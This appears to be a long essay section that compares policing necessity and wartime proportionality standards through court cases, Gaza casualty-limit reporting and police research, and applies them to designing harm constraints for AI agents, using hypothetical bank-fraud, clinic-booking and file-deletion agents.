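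Israel's Supreme Court went further than the ICRC in its *Targeted Killings* judgment of December 2006. Two human rights organisations had challenged the army's policy of killing members of Palestinian armed groups. The court treated the situation as an international armed conflict and the men as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. It refused to declare the policy lawful or unlawful as a whole and instead set conditions for each attack. Soldiers needed reliable information about the target. They could not kill him if a less harmful means was available, so they had to arrest, interrogate and try him if they could. The court cited *McCann* in support.

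Soldiers did not have to attempt an arrest that would put their own lives at too great a risk or do more harm to nearby civilians. The court also noted that arrests might be especially practical under occupation, where the army controls the area. The judgment is fairly weak evidence of a general rule of war because the court based the duty to arrest on the proportionality principle in Israeli domestic law. But it does show that a court can require less harmful means during an armed conflict without forbidding the army to fight.

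### The test as a rule for choosing among options

A developer could turn the absolute necessity test into a harm constraint for an AI agent. Before doing anything harmful, the agent would check that its aim is on a fixed list and that the harm it would prevent is likely and too close for it to wait. It would then list its options, including doing nothing, and estimate each option's chance of achieving the aim and the harm it would probably do. It would discard every option whose chance of success is below a required level and choose the least harmful of the rest. If even that option would do more harm than it prevents, the agent would have to give up its aim, as the police should have done in *Nachova*. Otherwise it would act, and stop as soon as the need had passed.

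Suppose an agent monitors payments for a bank. Someone using a customer's account has just ordered a transfer of $15,000 to a roofing firm she has never paid, and the money will leave in ten minutes. The agent puts the chance of fraud at 30%. It can notify the customer, delay the payment for a day or freeze the account. The table uses made-up figures. The chance of success is the chance that a measure prevents the loss if the payment is fraudulent. The expected harm is the average harm the measure itself does to everyone affected, including bystanders such as an honest roofer who gets the money late.

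| Option | Chance of success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the customer | 50% | $5 |
| Delay the payment for a day | 90% | $60 |
| Freeze the account | 95% | $600 |

If the required chance of success is 90%, the agent should delay the payment. A notification alone would fail too often, because the customer may not see it in time or may believe a fraudster's story. A freeze would work slightly more often but do ten times the harm, because she could not pay her rent or buy food. The agent should also notify her during the delay and release the money once she convincingly confirms the payment. If the transfer were not due for three days, the agent would have time to ask her first and could not yet justify a delay.

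### When a milder option is slightly less likely to work

The answer in this example depends heavily on the required chance of success. If the developer raises it from 90% to 92%, a delay no longer qualifies and the agent must freeze the account, which has ten times the expected harm.

The law's wording does not settle what the level should be. Under the UN principles, officials may use force only if other means are "ineffective or without any promise of achieving the intended result". Read literally, this rule would allow the agent only to notify the customer, because a notification has a 50% chance of success. One could instead count a milder option only if it works at least as well as the harsher one. The agent would then have to freeze the account, and the duty to use less harmful means would seldom restrain anyone, because the harshest option is often the most reliable.

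The cases suggest that whether officials may reject a milder option depends on what happens if it fails. In *Nachova*, the only risk was that two harmless men might escape, so the police had to accept it. In *McCann*, the soldiers in Gibraltar feared a bomb. The majority criticised the authorities because it was unclear whether the soldiers had been trained to consider shooting to wound. The dissenters replied that a wounded suspect might still detonate the bomb. Neither side said how much less reliable a milder option may be before officials can reject it. The rules for war leave the same gap. Under Section IX, soldiers are not expected to accept any additional risk, while the Israeli court expected them to accept some.

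A developer could avoid a fixed level by having the agent compare each option with the next harsher one. With a 30% chance of fraud, the expected loss on the payment is $4,500. A delay is 40 percentage points more likely to succeed than a notification, so it prevents another $1,800 of expected loss and adds only $55 of harm. A freeze is 5 points more likely to succeed than a delay, so it prevents another $225 but adds $540 of harm, and the agent should stop at the delay. This method is less arbitrary than a fixed level, and small changes in reliability cause large jumps in harm only when the stakes justify them.

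But it also weakens the idea of last resort, because a harsh measure becomes acceptable whenever the stakes are high enough. On the same figures, the agent could freeze the account for any payment above $36,000. The method also depends on the accuracy of the agent's estimates. Suppose another program flags the $15,000 payment as possible fraud, and the agent treats the fraud as confirmed. The extra loss that a freeze prevents then rises from $225 to $750, which is more than the extra harm, so the agent freezes the account. The planners in Gibraltar made the same mistake when they treated a suspected bomb as a certain one. To guard against this, a bank could require every program to report how confident it is in each warning. It could also let the agent delay payments by itself but require it to ask an employee before freezing an account.

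## Weighing harm against benefit in policing and in war

Even the mildest action that would achieve an aim can do more harm than the aim is worth. The police and wartime standards both have a proportionality test for such cases, but the two tests compare different things.

### The two formulas

Policing proportionality requires that

*H*(target) + *H*(bystanders) ≤ *T*

where *H* is the harm that the force is likely to do and *T* is the harm it is likely to prevent. The target's own life counts as a cost, as Gaggioli explains, so if police shoot a man with a knife, the danger to his victims has to justify his death. The left-hand side is not a simple body count, however, because someone who causes a danger and could end it has a weaker claim to protection than a bystander. When the force is potentially lethal, only danger to people's lives or bodies counts towards *T*.

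The wartime rule is in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It adds up the expected civilian deaths, injuries and property damage, and prohibits the attack if the total would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". As an inequality:

*H*(civilians) ≤ *M*(*A*)

Here *A* is the military advantage the attacker anticipates, such as the destruction of an ammunition dump, and it need not save anyone's life. *M*(*A*) is the greatest civilian harm that would not be excessive for an advantage of that size. The treaty does not specify how to determine this limit.

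An attack that satisfies the inequality is still unlawful if the attacker has not taken all feasible precautions, as the ICRC notes.

### What a reasonable attacker would expect

The best-known judicial statement of the wartime test comes from the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo from September 1992 to August 1994. The ICTY, the tribunal that had decided *Tadić*, convicted him of terrorising and murdering civilians. *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003) set out the test as whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The test therefore depends on expected harm rather than actual deaths, and an attacker cannot escape it by ignoring information he has.

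The judges discussed the test in connection with a football tournament. On 1 June 1993, residents of the suburb of Dobrinja set up a pitch in a car park with blocks of flats on three sides and a hill on the fourth, hoping it would be safe from shelling. About 200 people came to watch. During the second match, two shells exploded there, killing more than 10 people and injuring about 100. According to the tribunal's summary, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), half of the victims were soldiers.

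There was no evidence that the Bosnian Serb troops knew about the match, and the majority held that they had shelled a civilian area indiscriminately. The majority added that even if the troops had known and had aimed at the soldiers in the crowd, the attack would have been unlawful, because anyone would have expected it to cause excessive harm to the civilians. This finding is hypothetical, and the judges did not say how many civilian deaths would have been acceptable. But it shows that a large number of lawful targets in a crowd does not make an attack on the crowd proportionate.

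### Comparing lives with military advantage

The usual objection to the wartime formula is that its two sides, such as civilian lives and the value of destroying a bridge, share no unit. In 2000, a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY prosecutor acknowledged that the comparison is often between "unlike quantities and values". It thought the extreme cases were easy. An army may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but it may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. For the cases in between, the committee proposed relying on the judgement of a "reasonable military commander". It conceded that a human rights lawyer and a commander would probably value the two sides differently, and that commanders from different armies would not always agree.

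This reply is adequate for extreme cases. In close cases, it lets members of one profession decide how much weight to give civilian lives, though they are trained to win battles and are responsible for their own soldiers' lives. The committee also left open how much danger commanders must accept for their own forces to spare civilians.

People often compare things that have no common unit. Courts, for example, award money for a lost leg, and the awards are fairly consistent. Judges can be consistent because they have thousands of published awards to compare, whereas armies keep most targeting decisions secret and few reach a court. When lives are at stake on both sides, the policing formula largely avoids the need to compare unlike things.

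### Casualty limits and the war in Gaza

Armies deal with the missing unit partly by setting numbers in advance. Before an air strike, planners estimate how many civilians it would harm, based on factors such as the weapon's blast radius and the number of people likely to be in the building. Commanders may set a limit on expected civilian casualties, above which a strike needs approval from a higher rank. Such a limit is a rough substitute for *M*(*A*) for a whole class of targets. These limits are among the political ones that Boddens Hosang describes, which are usually tighter than the law. In some recent operations, commanders allowed no expected civilian harm.

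The limits that Israel reportedly used in Gaza were far looser. The fullest account is Kingsley's *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. On 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas-led attack on Israel began, the military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to order strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians each. According to Reuters' summary, carried by Dawn, the army also removed a daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger. On a few occasions, according to the version in Country News, the high command approved strikes that it knew would put as many as 100 civilians at risk.

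In April 2024, +972 Magazine had reported similar figures in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Two of its sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas member marked as a target by Lavender, an AI system. They said the army several times authorised more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander, and that in the past it had allowed none for low-ranking fighters.

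The estimates of civilian harm were also apparently poor. The army often bombed these men at home, and Fortune (2024) repeats +972's finding that some of the automated systems misjudged how many other people were in the building. Reuters, in a report carried by Nukta, mentions a "crude statistical model". If the estimate is wrong, even a strict limit gives little protection. Airwars, a London conflict monitor whose data The New York Times used, documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people.

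The Israeli army acknowledged changing its rules but said it had consistently followed the law, and it accused Hamas of hiding among civilians, The Forward reports. The army also denied using an AI system to identify fighters and called Lavender "simply a database", according to The Conversation. Both investigations rely on insiders, but they closely agree on the limit of about 20, and the army did not deny loosening its rules.

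Whether a particular strike was lawful depends on the target's importance and on what the officers knew, but it is hard to see how killing one low-ranking fighter could usually justify 20 expected civilian deaths. The reports also show that such limits are unstable. Between 6 and 8 October, the organisation carrying out the strikes sharply raised the number of civilians an officer could put at risk, although Article 51(5)(b) had not changed.

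### The gas in the Moscow theatre

Police must avoid harm to bystanders as far as possible, but they sometimes have to put innocent people in danger to save them. The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011).

On 23 October 2002, Chechen separatists seized a Moscow theatre with about 900 people inside. They placed bombs in the auditorium and demanded that Russia withdraw its troops from Chechnya. On the third day, security forces filled the auditorium with a narcotic gas and stormed the building. Most of the attackers lost consciousness and no bomb went off, but about 125 hostages died. The government attributed the deaths to illness and exhaustion. In Finogenov and Others v. Russia (available on BAILII), the European Court of Human Rights called it "unthinkable" that so many people of different ages had died at almost the same time from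 unrelated health problems, and treated the gas as a primary cause.

The court nevertheless held that neither the storming nor the use of gas violated the right to life. The bombs could have killed everyone in the auditorium, and the authorities had good reason to regard an assault as the lesser evil. They had little time and no control over the building, so the court gave them some leeway on military and technical questions. It accepted that the gas made an explosion less likely, even though the gas did not work instantly. The gas was dangerous, but the authorities did not intend it to kill, and it left the hostages "a high chance of survival", provided the rescue was efficient.

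The court did find a violation in the rescue, which was badly organised. The authorities had about two days to prepare and controlled the area outside the theatre. They expected casualties from bullets or explosions and reinforced the hospitals mainly with surgeons, but the victims needed toxicologists. Nobody told most of the medics about the gas in advance. The mass evacuation began at least 80 minutes after the gas was released, although longer exposure made death more likely. Rescue workers laid many unconscious people on their backs, where they could choke. There was too little of the main antidote. One hospital received 213 victims within half an hour, while another, 20 metres from the theatre, received far fewer than planned. About 60 of the dead showed no sign of treatment.

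The two findings are closely connected. The use of gas was proportionate only because most hostages were likely to survive it, and their survival depended on what the authorities did next. People who choose a dangerous measure because its harm is treatable must therefore be ready to treat it. The finding on the gas itself is less secure, because Russia kept the formula secret and the court said it could not assess whether the dose was right.

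### Shooting down a hijacked airliner

If the bystanders are certain to die, a court may refuse to weigh their lives against others at all. Germany passed an Aviation Security Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a 2003 incident in which a man in a small plane threatened to crash into the European Central Bank in Frankfurt. Section 14(3) allowed the air force to shoot down a plane that someone intended to use to kill people, if nothing else could avert the danger. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck the provision down.

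The court held that the state would violate the human dignity of the passengers and crew by killing them as a means to save others. It rejected the argument that they would die anyway, reasoning that the law protects a life regardless of how long it will last. It called the idea that passengers accept this risk when they board a plane "an entirely preposterous fiction". The state has a duty to protect people on the ground, but only by means the constitution allows.

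The judges also doubted that officials would know enough to make such a decision. A pilots' association told them that information from interceptor jets is vague even in good weather, and a cabin crew organisation said messages from the cabin to the ground are slow and unreliable. In the Frankfurt incident, the man turned out to be confused and landed after the authorities met his demand for a phone call.

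If everyone on board is an attacker, dignity does not rule out shooting the plane down. The attackers are responsible for the danger and can end it by turning away, so the harm to them weighs less. The court still declared the whole provision void, because the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons for disaster relief. It did not decide how criminal law should treat someone who shot down an airliner anyway, or what the state may do in war or against an attack meant to destroy it.

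It is debatable whether the state would be using the passengers as a means. Their deaths are arguably a side effect, since shooting down the plane would save the people on the ground just as well if it had no passengers. The argument from uncertainty is harder to dispute, because the state would be causing practically certain deaths to avert a danger it could not confirm. The ruling also rests on the German constitution. The European Court discussed the ruling in *Finogenov* but did not adopt it as a general rule, noting instead that the hostages' situation was less desperate than that of passengers on a hijacked plane.

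### A calculation under both rules

Suppose a man is driving a truck bomb towards a barracks where 40 soldiers are asleep. If the bomb gets there, it will kill them all. The authorities can either block the road ahead or destroy the truck with a missile as it passes a café, which would kill three customers.

| | Missile | Roadblock |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping the truck | 95% | 80% |
| Expected deaths in the barracks | 2 | 8 |
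| Café customers killed | 3 | 0 |
| Expected deaths of the driver | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total expected deaths | 6 | 8.2 |

The missile saves 2.2 more people on average, but the authorities know that it will kill three bystanders.

If the driver is an enemy fighter in an armed conflict, his death does not count as harm. The commander weighs three civilian deaths against the advantage of destroying a large bomb and protecting 40 soldiers, and many reasonable commanders would probably not find the harm excessive. The duty to take precautions would require the roadblock if it worked about as well as the missile. But the roadblock is 15 percentage points less likely to stop the truck, so the commander has a fairly good argument for the missile.

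In peacetime, the missile also satisfies the simple policing formula, since it kills four people, including the driver, and prevents 38 expected deaths. It does better than the roadblock, preventing six more deaths in the barracks while causing 3.8 more elsewhere. But a court applying the policing standard would probably still rule it out. Force must be absolutely necessary, and police who have an 80% chance of stopping the truck without hurting any bystanders would struggle to show that they had to kill three. The German court similarly noted that even a plane carrying only attackers should not be shot down over a densely populated area if the debris is certain to hurt someone on the ground.

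The policing standard thus sets a lower limit on harm than the wartime standard and also restricts what officials may knowingly do to bystanders, even when more people die as a result. Anyone who thinks only the total number of deaths matters will see this as a serious defect. The best reply is that the three customers have done nothing to lose their protection, and that the figure of 2.2 lives saved depends on officials' hurried estimates. If the roadblock's true chance of success were 87%, the missile would no longer save any lives on balance.

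The answer might change if the harm to bystanders were only a risk. Suppose the alternative to the roadblock were a gas that gave each of 30 customers a 10% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths would again be three, but each customer would probably survive, as most of the hostages in Moscow did. *Finogenov* gives this option only limited support, because the gas in Moscow was meant to save the hostages, who were already in mortal danger, whereas the customers would bear a new risk for the benefit of others.

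### What would count as an advantage for an AI agent

An AI agent in civilian life has no military advantage to weigh against harm, so a developer using the wartime formula would need a substitute, most obviously the value of the task to the user. The agent could then harm strangers for its user's profit or convenience, as long as the harm was not excessive. Almost anything a user wants could count as an advantage, whereas an army at least has to show a gain against an enemy.

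The policing formula would count only the harm that the agent prevents. Suppose a user wants a choice of times for a routine check-up, and the agent books appointments at five clinics, planning to cancel four the evening before. The user's convenience would not count towards *T*, so the agent could not justify keeping other patients out of those appointments. If the user had symptoms that needed urgent attention, *T* would be larger, but the agent would still have to use the least harmful means, such as phoning one clinic.

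Taken literally, the policing formula is too strict for ordinary life. People may take the last table in a restaurant or outbid a rival, even though someone else loses out. A developer would have to exclude such fair competition from the definition of harm. Neither formula gives a common unit for comparing harm with benefit, which would also be a problem because lives would seldom be at stake on both sides. It is unclear, for example, how much of a stranger's lost data is equivalent to a given risk to a user's savings.

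Someone has to set these values. Users are poorly placed to do so because they benefit from the task and may never meet the people harmed, and an agent trained to complete tasks may share their bias. There is also no profession of agents whose shared experience could define a "reasonable agent", as the ICTY committee relied on reasonable commanders. In *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defence*, Roscini (2026) argues that necessity and proportionality depend so much on context that they would be very difficult to translate into computer code. This is a third kind of proportionality, which limits how a state may respond to an armed attack, but the difficulty is much the same.

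Developers could set the values for common types of harm in advance and leave the agent to estimate the facts. This would be more consistent than making a fresh judgement in every task. But developers profit when agents complete more tasks, and the reports from Gaza suggest that an organisation can quickly relax its own limits under pressure. Limits would be harder to relax if the developer had to publish them and get outside approval to change them.

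### Small harms over millions of tasks

Soldiers and police officers make each decision separately, but copies of one AI agent may apply the same rule millions of times. Suppose each late cancellation at a clinic has a 5% chance of leaving an appointment empty that another patient could have used. Four cancellations then waste 0.2 appointments on average, which seems a small harm compared with the user's convenience. If agents make four such cancellations a million times a month, they waste 200,000 appointments on average.

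Repetition does not by itself make a trade worse, because the benefits multiply too. If a million users each gain more than others lose, the total is still a gain. But the total may look worse than any single task for several reasons. The same people, here patients who have no agent, may lose each time. The benefit may also shrink as the practice spreads, since users gain little from holding five appointments once everyone else does it and the clinics all appear full. And the copies share their mistakes, whereas some errors cancel out when people decide independently. If the true chance of an empty appointment is 20%, every agent underestimates the harm in the same way, and the monthly loss is 800,000 appointments.

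The law of war does little to limit cumulative harm. *Strategic Proportionality* explains that the wartime rule applies to specific attacks, not to the total harm from a campaign. In the *Kupreškić* judgment of January 2000, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) suggested that repeated attacks, each of doubtful legality, might together be unlawful if they endangered civilians too much. The ICTY committee replied a few months later that lawful attacks do not become a crime merely because their harm accumulates. It was prepared to compare all the civilian victims with the campaign's aims, but found it unclear how to apply the judgment in practice. The daily limit that the Israeli army removed in 2023 did restrict cumulative harm, but it was the army's own policy rather than a legal rule.

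The policing cases offer a better model, because some of them assess a general rule as well as a single use of force. In *Nachova*, the European Court condemned the regulations that allowed military police to shoot any fleeing conscript. The German court assessed the Aviation Security Act before anyone had used it to shoot down a plane. A developer could likewise assess a harm constraint by the total harm it would permit across all tasks, and by who would suffer it. The developer could then set a limit on that total and change the constraint if the agents came close to the limit. Since each agent sees only its own task, the developer would have to collect the figures from all of them.

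## Planning before force, and what policing research shows

Whether force is necessary often depends on decisions officials made much earlier. In *McCann*, planning mistakes left the soldiers almost no choice by the time they fired. The policing and wartime standards therefore both include duties that apply before anyone uses force. Several large studies of police offer some evidence on whether such duties reduce harm.

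### Before an arrest and before an attack

Suppose a man with a knife is shouting in a car park. If officers stop ten metres away behind a parked car, they have time to talk to him, wait for colleagues and fetch a shield. If they walk up to him and he lifts his arm, they may have a second to decide whether to shoot. Under the policing standard, a court can examine the approach as well as the shot. The state must plan the operation and supply less-lethal tools. The UN principles on firearms also require officers to identify themselves and warn that they are about to shoot, early enough for the person to comply, unless a warning would endanger someone or clearly be pointless.

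In war, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, and they must warn civilians in advance if circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must attack the one likely to endanger civilians least. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful or that the civilian harm would be excessive. According to *Principle of precautions in attack*, a guide from the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia, the central duties are also part of customary law, so they bind states that never joined the Protocol.

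"Feasible" usually means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. Queguiner argues in the ICRC's journal that these are clear standards of conduct even though their flexible wording allows for honest mistakes.

Police and wartime duties protect different people. A police warning gives the suspect a chance to surrender, while a wartime warning gives civilians a chance to leave. An army may omit the warning to keep the advantage of surprise. When an attacker chooses a smaller bomb, it is to spare nearby civilians, and the attacker does not have to give enemy fighters time or distance to surrender.

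The wartime rules on timing are at least as demanding as those for police. In remarks published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021), one speaker describes taking precautions as a continuous duty that lasts until the attack and sometimes continues during it. In the speaker's view, the duty falls on anyone with the authority and practical ability to take a precaution, although some states have declared that certain precautions concern only commanders above a given level.

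### Two seconds on a doorsill

American courts long disagreed about how much of an encounter a judge should examine. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) settled part of the dispute. In April 2016, Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling a highway outside Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Felix ordered him out of the car, Barnes opened the door but then restarted the engine. As the car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill. His head was above the roof, so he could not see inside. He fired two shots, the first two seconds after he jumped. Barnes stopped the car before he died.

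Barnes's mother sued. The lower courts applied a "moment-of-threat" rule, under which they considered only the danger at the time of the shooting. Felix won because a man clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life. One appeals judge followed the rule because precedent required it, but wrote that the shooting was unreasonable in light of the wider circumstances.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule. The reasonableness test from *Graham* requires judges to consider all the circumstances, and the Court held that this inquiry "has no time limit". Earlier events can help either side. In a 2014 case, for example, the Court found that police were justified in shooting a driver whose car had almost stopped, partly because he had just led them on a five-minute chase at speeds that sometimes passed 100 miles per hour.

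The Court sent the case back without deciding whether creating a danger counts against an officer, because the lower courts had never considered the question. Felix had argued that an officer keeps the right to defend himself even if he made a mistake earlier.

Felix's argument has some merit, since an officer who has blundered may still be about to die. But if courts ignored the blunder, officers could recklessly create the need to shoot. Four justices stressed in a concurring opinion that an officer has no safe option when a driver pulls away. Letting the driver go may endanger the public, and police chases reportedly killed more than 500 bystanders between 2017 and 2022. The justices also called the danger of jumping on the car "readily apparent". The choice was hard, but a court can still ask whether Felix chose badly. It could do so as the European Court did in *McCann*, where it assessed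 the shots and the planning separately and faulted only the planning.

Police departments can set their own rules before the courts settle the question. According to the Indianapolis Recorder's *IMPD updates use-of-force policies*, police there must try to slow encounters down and must never knowingly escalate them. Felix's shots would have broken a rule that New York's police department adopted in 1972, which banned officers from shooting at a moving vehicle unless someone inside was using deadly force by means other than the vehicle itself.

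### New York's shooting rules

Before August 1972, New York state law let police shoot to defend life or to arrest people for certain violent felonies. The department's much stricter new order required officers to try "every other reasonable means" before using a gun, barred them from firing where innocent people might be endangered, and banned warning shots. A board chaired by the department's highest-ranking officer reviewed every shot and could recommend retraining, discipline, a transfer or referral to a prosecutor. Of the measures researchers have evaluated, this order comes closest to the policing standard's last-resort requirement.

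Fyfe (1978), in *Administrative Interventions Upon Police Shooting Discretion*, analysed 3,827 reports by officers who had fired their guns between 1971 and 1975. The average number of officers who fired each week fell by 29.9% after the order, from 18.4 to 12.9. The drop was steepest where the rule had changed most. Shots fired to stop a crime or a fleeing suspect fell from 3.9 to 0.6 a week, while shots in defence of life fell only from 11.9 to 9.0. Arrests for violent felonies rose every year and the number of homicides stayed fairly stable, so a fall in violent crime does not explain the drop.

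According to the Police Executive Research Forum (2020), an American policing research organisation, the police union had warned that the policy would endanger officers. Fyfe found instead that fewer officers died or suffered serious injuries in the line of duty.

The study has no comparison city and covers only 19 months before the order. The number of officers who fired had peaked in May and June 1972 and was already falling when the order took effect in mid-August, so part of the decline may have been a return to normal. The data also came from officers' own reports. After the ban on warning shots, far more of them reported that they had "tripped on curbs" and fired into the air by accident. Fyfe thought officers had probably changed their reports more than their behaviour.

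Deaths, which are harder to conceal, also fell. The New York Times' *Not-So-Trigger-Happy New York City Police Officers* reports 88 fatal police shootings in 1971, 66 in 1972 and 39 in 1978. The order therefore seems likely to have saved lives. But the department introduced the rule and the review board together, so nobody can tell how well the rule would have worked without the board.

White's *Assessing the Impact of Administrative Policy on Use of Deadly Force* cites considerable research, beyond the New York case, in which internal rules changed how often and in what situations police fired their guns. Terrill and Paoline's *Police Use of Less Lethal Force* (2017) examined milder kinds of force. It compared 3,340 incidents from three American police departments with policies of differing strictness, and found that officers under the strictest policy used force less readily. However, three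 departments are a small sample, and they may also have differed in leadership, training or local crime.

### Teaching officers to use time and distance

The best-studied de-escalation course is Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT), which the Police Executive Research Forum developed. It prepares officers to deal with people who are behaving erratically and have no gun. Officers learn to recognise a mental health crisis, listen, pause before approaching if they safely can, and keep enough distance to react.

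Robin Engel and colleagues tested the course in Louisville, Kentucky. They sorted nine police divisions into three groups and drew lots for the order of training, according to CrimeSolutions' *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-Escalation Training*, a US Justice Department review. In 2019, 1,049 officers took the course, and each group served as a comparison until its turn came. In *Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training*, Engel, Corsaro and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 1,563 officers in six Indianapolis districts. To save time, the Indianapolis police cut the course from twelve hours to eight and dropped the practice scenarios.

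New Jersey tried a much larger reform, covering more than 500 departments and 31,000 officers. It combined ICAT with a course on stopping colleagues' misconduct, a stricter statewide policy on force and a public database. *Examining Police Reforms in New Jersey* (Corsaro, Isaza and colleagues, 2025) compared police records from before and after each step. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the Louisville study.

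| | People subjected to force | Civilians injured | Officers injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisville | 28% fewer | 26% fewer | 36% fewer |
| Indianapolis, after about 12 months | 19.6% fewer | 25.2% fewer | No significant change |
| New Jersey, after training | No significant change in reports of force | Modest increase after 12 months | No significant change |

The first two studies have the stronger design because the groups were trained in random order. But each city had only three groups, so a local event at the wrong time could distort the result. Arrests in Indianapolis also fell by 15.3% over the same period, and fewer arrests mean fewer occasions for force. Engel and colleagues calculate that if the drop in arrests explains as much of the decline in force as it could, the course reduced force by only 5.0%. This estimate is probably too low, since officers who have learned to calm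 people down may also arrest fewer of them.

It is also unclear why the course worked in Indianapolis. Officers' attitudes to force improved after the training and had largely returned to their earlier level four months later, but use of force was still down by 18.3% after 18 months. The department had built de-escalation into its other courses and policies, and its report forms now include a question about which de-escalation tactics officers used, so officers may have responded to what the department expected of them. Officers who felt that supervisors and colleagues supported the techniques reported using them more often. Yet fewer than 15% said their supervisor reinforced the techniques every week.

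The New Jersey results are harder to interpret. In the year after the reform was fully in place, reports of force rose significantly, and injuries rose at a similar rate. Arrests for serious offences rose even faster as the state recovered from the pandemic. Between 2018 and 2023, however, force rose by 5.0% while those arrests fell by 2.1%. Some of the increase may reflect better records, because the state began requiring reports on a central platform in October 2020. Corsaro and colleagues also examined 27 departments individually and found no meaningful change in most. In the departments with a significant change, force rose more often than it fell.

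The New Jersey result therefore counts against the idea that the course reduces force wherever officers take it. Weak enforcement could be part of the reason, since investigators upheld only 19 of 2,504 complaints of improper force between 2021 and 2023. But that figure does not show how many complaints were justified, and nobody has tested this explanation.

### Teaching officers to question a first impression

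*A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah, 2023), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, reports a larger randomised trial in Chicago. The trial tested training based on the idea that stress and time pressure lead officers to settle too quickly on one interpretation of a situation. For example, an officer who sees something glint in a man's hand may conclude that it is a gun without considering that it could be a phone. Over four sessions of four hours each, officers learned to notice this habit, look for evidence against their first impression and ask themselves, "What else could I be missing?"

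In the trial, 1,059 of the 2,070 officers were assigned to the course, and the rest took ordinary police training. Over the next four months, the officers assigned to the course used non-lethal force 23% less often and made 23% fewer arrests for offences such as disorderly conduct, where officers often act out of irritation. They lost about half as many days to injuries on duty, and their overall activity, including traffic stops and gun seizures, did not decline.

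In computer tests, the trained officers noticed more evidence against their own conclusions than the untrained ones. They also reached those conclusions faster, although the researchers had expected them to be slower. In a shooting simulator, the trained officers fired more often at people who posed a deadly threat and no more often at anyone else. The course appears to have improved officers' judgement without making them slower or more passive.

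The effect on force was no longer statistically significant after four months, though the estimates are too imprecise to show when it faded. Over the whole year the reduction was about 12%. Only 20 incidents in the sample involved lethal force, too few to detect any effect on shootings. Trained and untrained officers worked side by side and may have influenced each other, which would make the course look less effective than it was. On the other hand, the researchers had designed the course they were evaluating, and they relied on officers' own reports of force.

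### Do officers use a milder weapon more often?

A milder weapon can increase total harm if officers use it much more often than the weapon it replaces. If a Taser does a third as much harm per use as a baton, but officers use it four times as often, total harm rises by a third.

Bocar Ba and Jeffrey Grogger found that when Chicago gave Tasers to ordinary patrol officers in 2010, officers at first used them mostly in addition to other kinds of force. After retraining, officers more often used Tasers in place of other force, but they replaced milder force as well as harsher force. Fewer officers were injured, but civilian injuries did not fall, and there was no sign that police fired their guns less.

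In 2019, Barak Ariel and colleagues published a randomised trial they ran with the City of London Police. On shifts when some officers carried Tasers, officers used force 48% more often, even though they rarely fired the Tasers. Assaults on officers also increased, and the researchers suggested that the sight of a weapon may provoke aggression. The City of London is a small and unusual police area with few assaults, so the effect may be a different size elsewhere. The two studies still give good reason to doubt that a milder weapon reduces harm by itself. They do not refute the duty to equip police with such weapons, which can save a life when the only other option is a gun. A department that issues these weapons also needs rules on when officers may use them, and should count every use.

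### What carries over to AI agents

None of these studies compares absolute necessity with wartime proportionality, and nobody has randomly assigned officers to one or the other. But the research gives fairly good evidence that police can use less force without putting themselves in more danger, and that clear limits, review and training can help. It also suggests ways to design a harm constraint for AI agents, though some of them depend on facts about people.

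Checking before acting probably carries over best to AI agents. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent finds a large folder called "old backup". It could look up when anyone last opened the folder and whether another program depends on it. If the agent is still unsure, it could ask the owner. As with an attack under Article 57, the duty to check should continue after the action has begun. If the first files the agent deletes turn out to be from last week, it should stop before it deletes the rest. Such checks help anyone whose information may be wrong, so the case for them does not depend on human psychology.

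The technique from the Chicago course is less certain to work for AI agents, because it counters the effects of stress, anger and fear on human judgement. An AI model may also stick with its first reading of a situation, but possibly for different reasons, so a developer would have to test whether asking the model for alternative explanations improves its decisions. A pause can help a police officer because the suspect may calm down, but it is unlikely to help an agent unless new information arrives or a person has time to object.

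Reversible steps keep an agent's other options open, much as distance does for a police officer. The agent can archive a folder instead of deleting it, or delay a payment instead of freezing an account. But the research on Tasers suggests that mild measures that are easy to use may be used too often.

Suppose the bank's agent can only freeze accounts, at an expected harm of $600 each, and freezes 100 a month. The bank then also lets it delay payments, at an expected harm of $60 each. The agent now freezes 20 accounts a month and delays payments in the other 80 cases, but it also delays 1,500 payments that it would previously have let through.

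| | Freezes | Delays | Expected harm per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | $60,000 |
| After | 20 | 1,580 | $106,800 |

If the bank counted only freezes, it would see an 80% improvement, even though total harm had risen by 78%. The extra delays might still be worthwhile if they stopped enough fraud. To find out, the bank would have to record every delay and check how many of the delayed payments were honest. The officers' reasons for using a milder tool may not apply to software, but an agent that is penalized for missed fraud and not for needless delays has a similar incentive.

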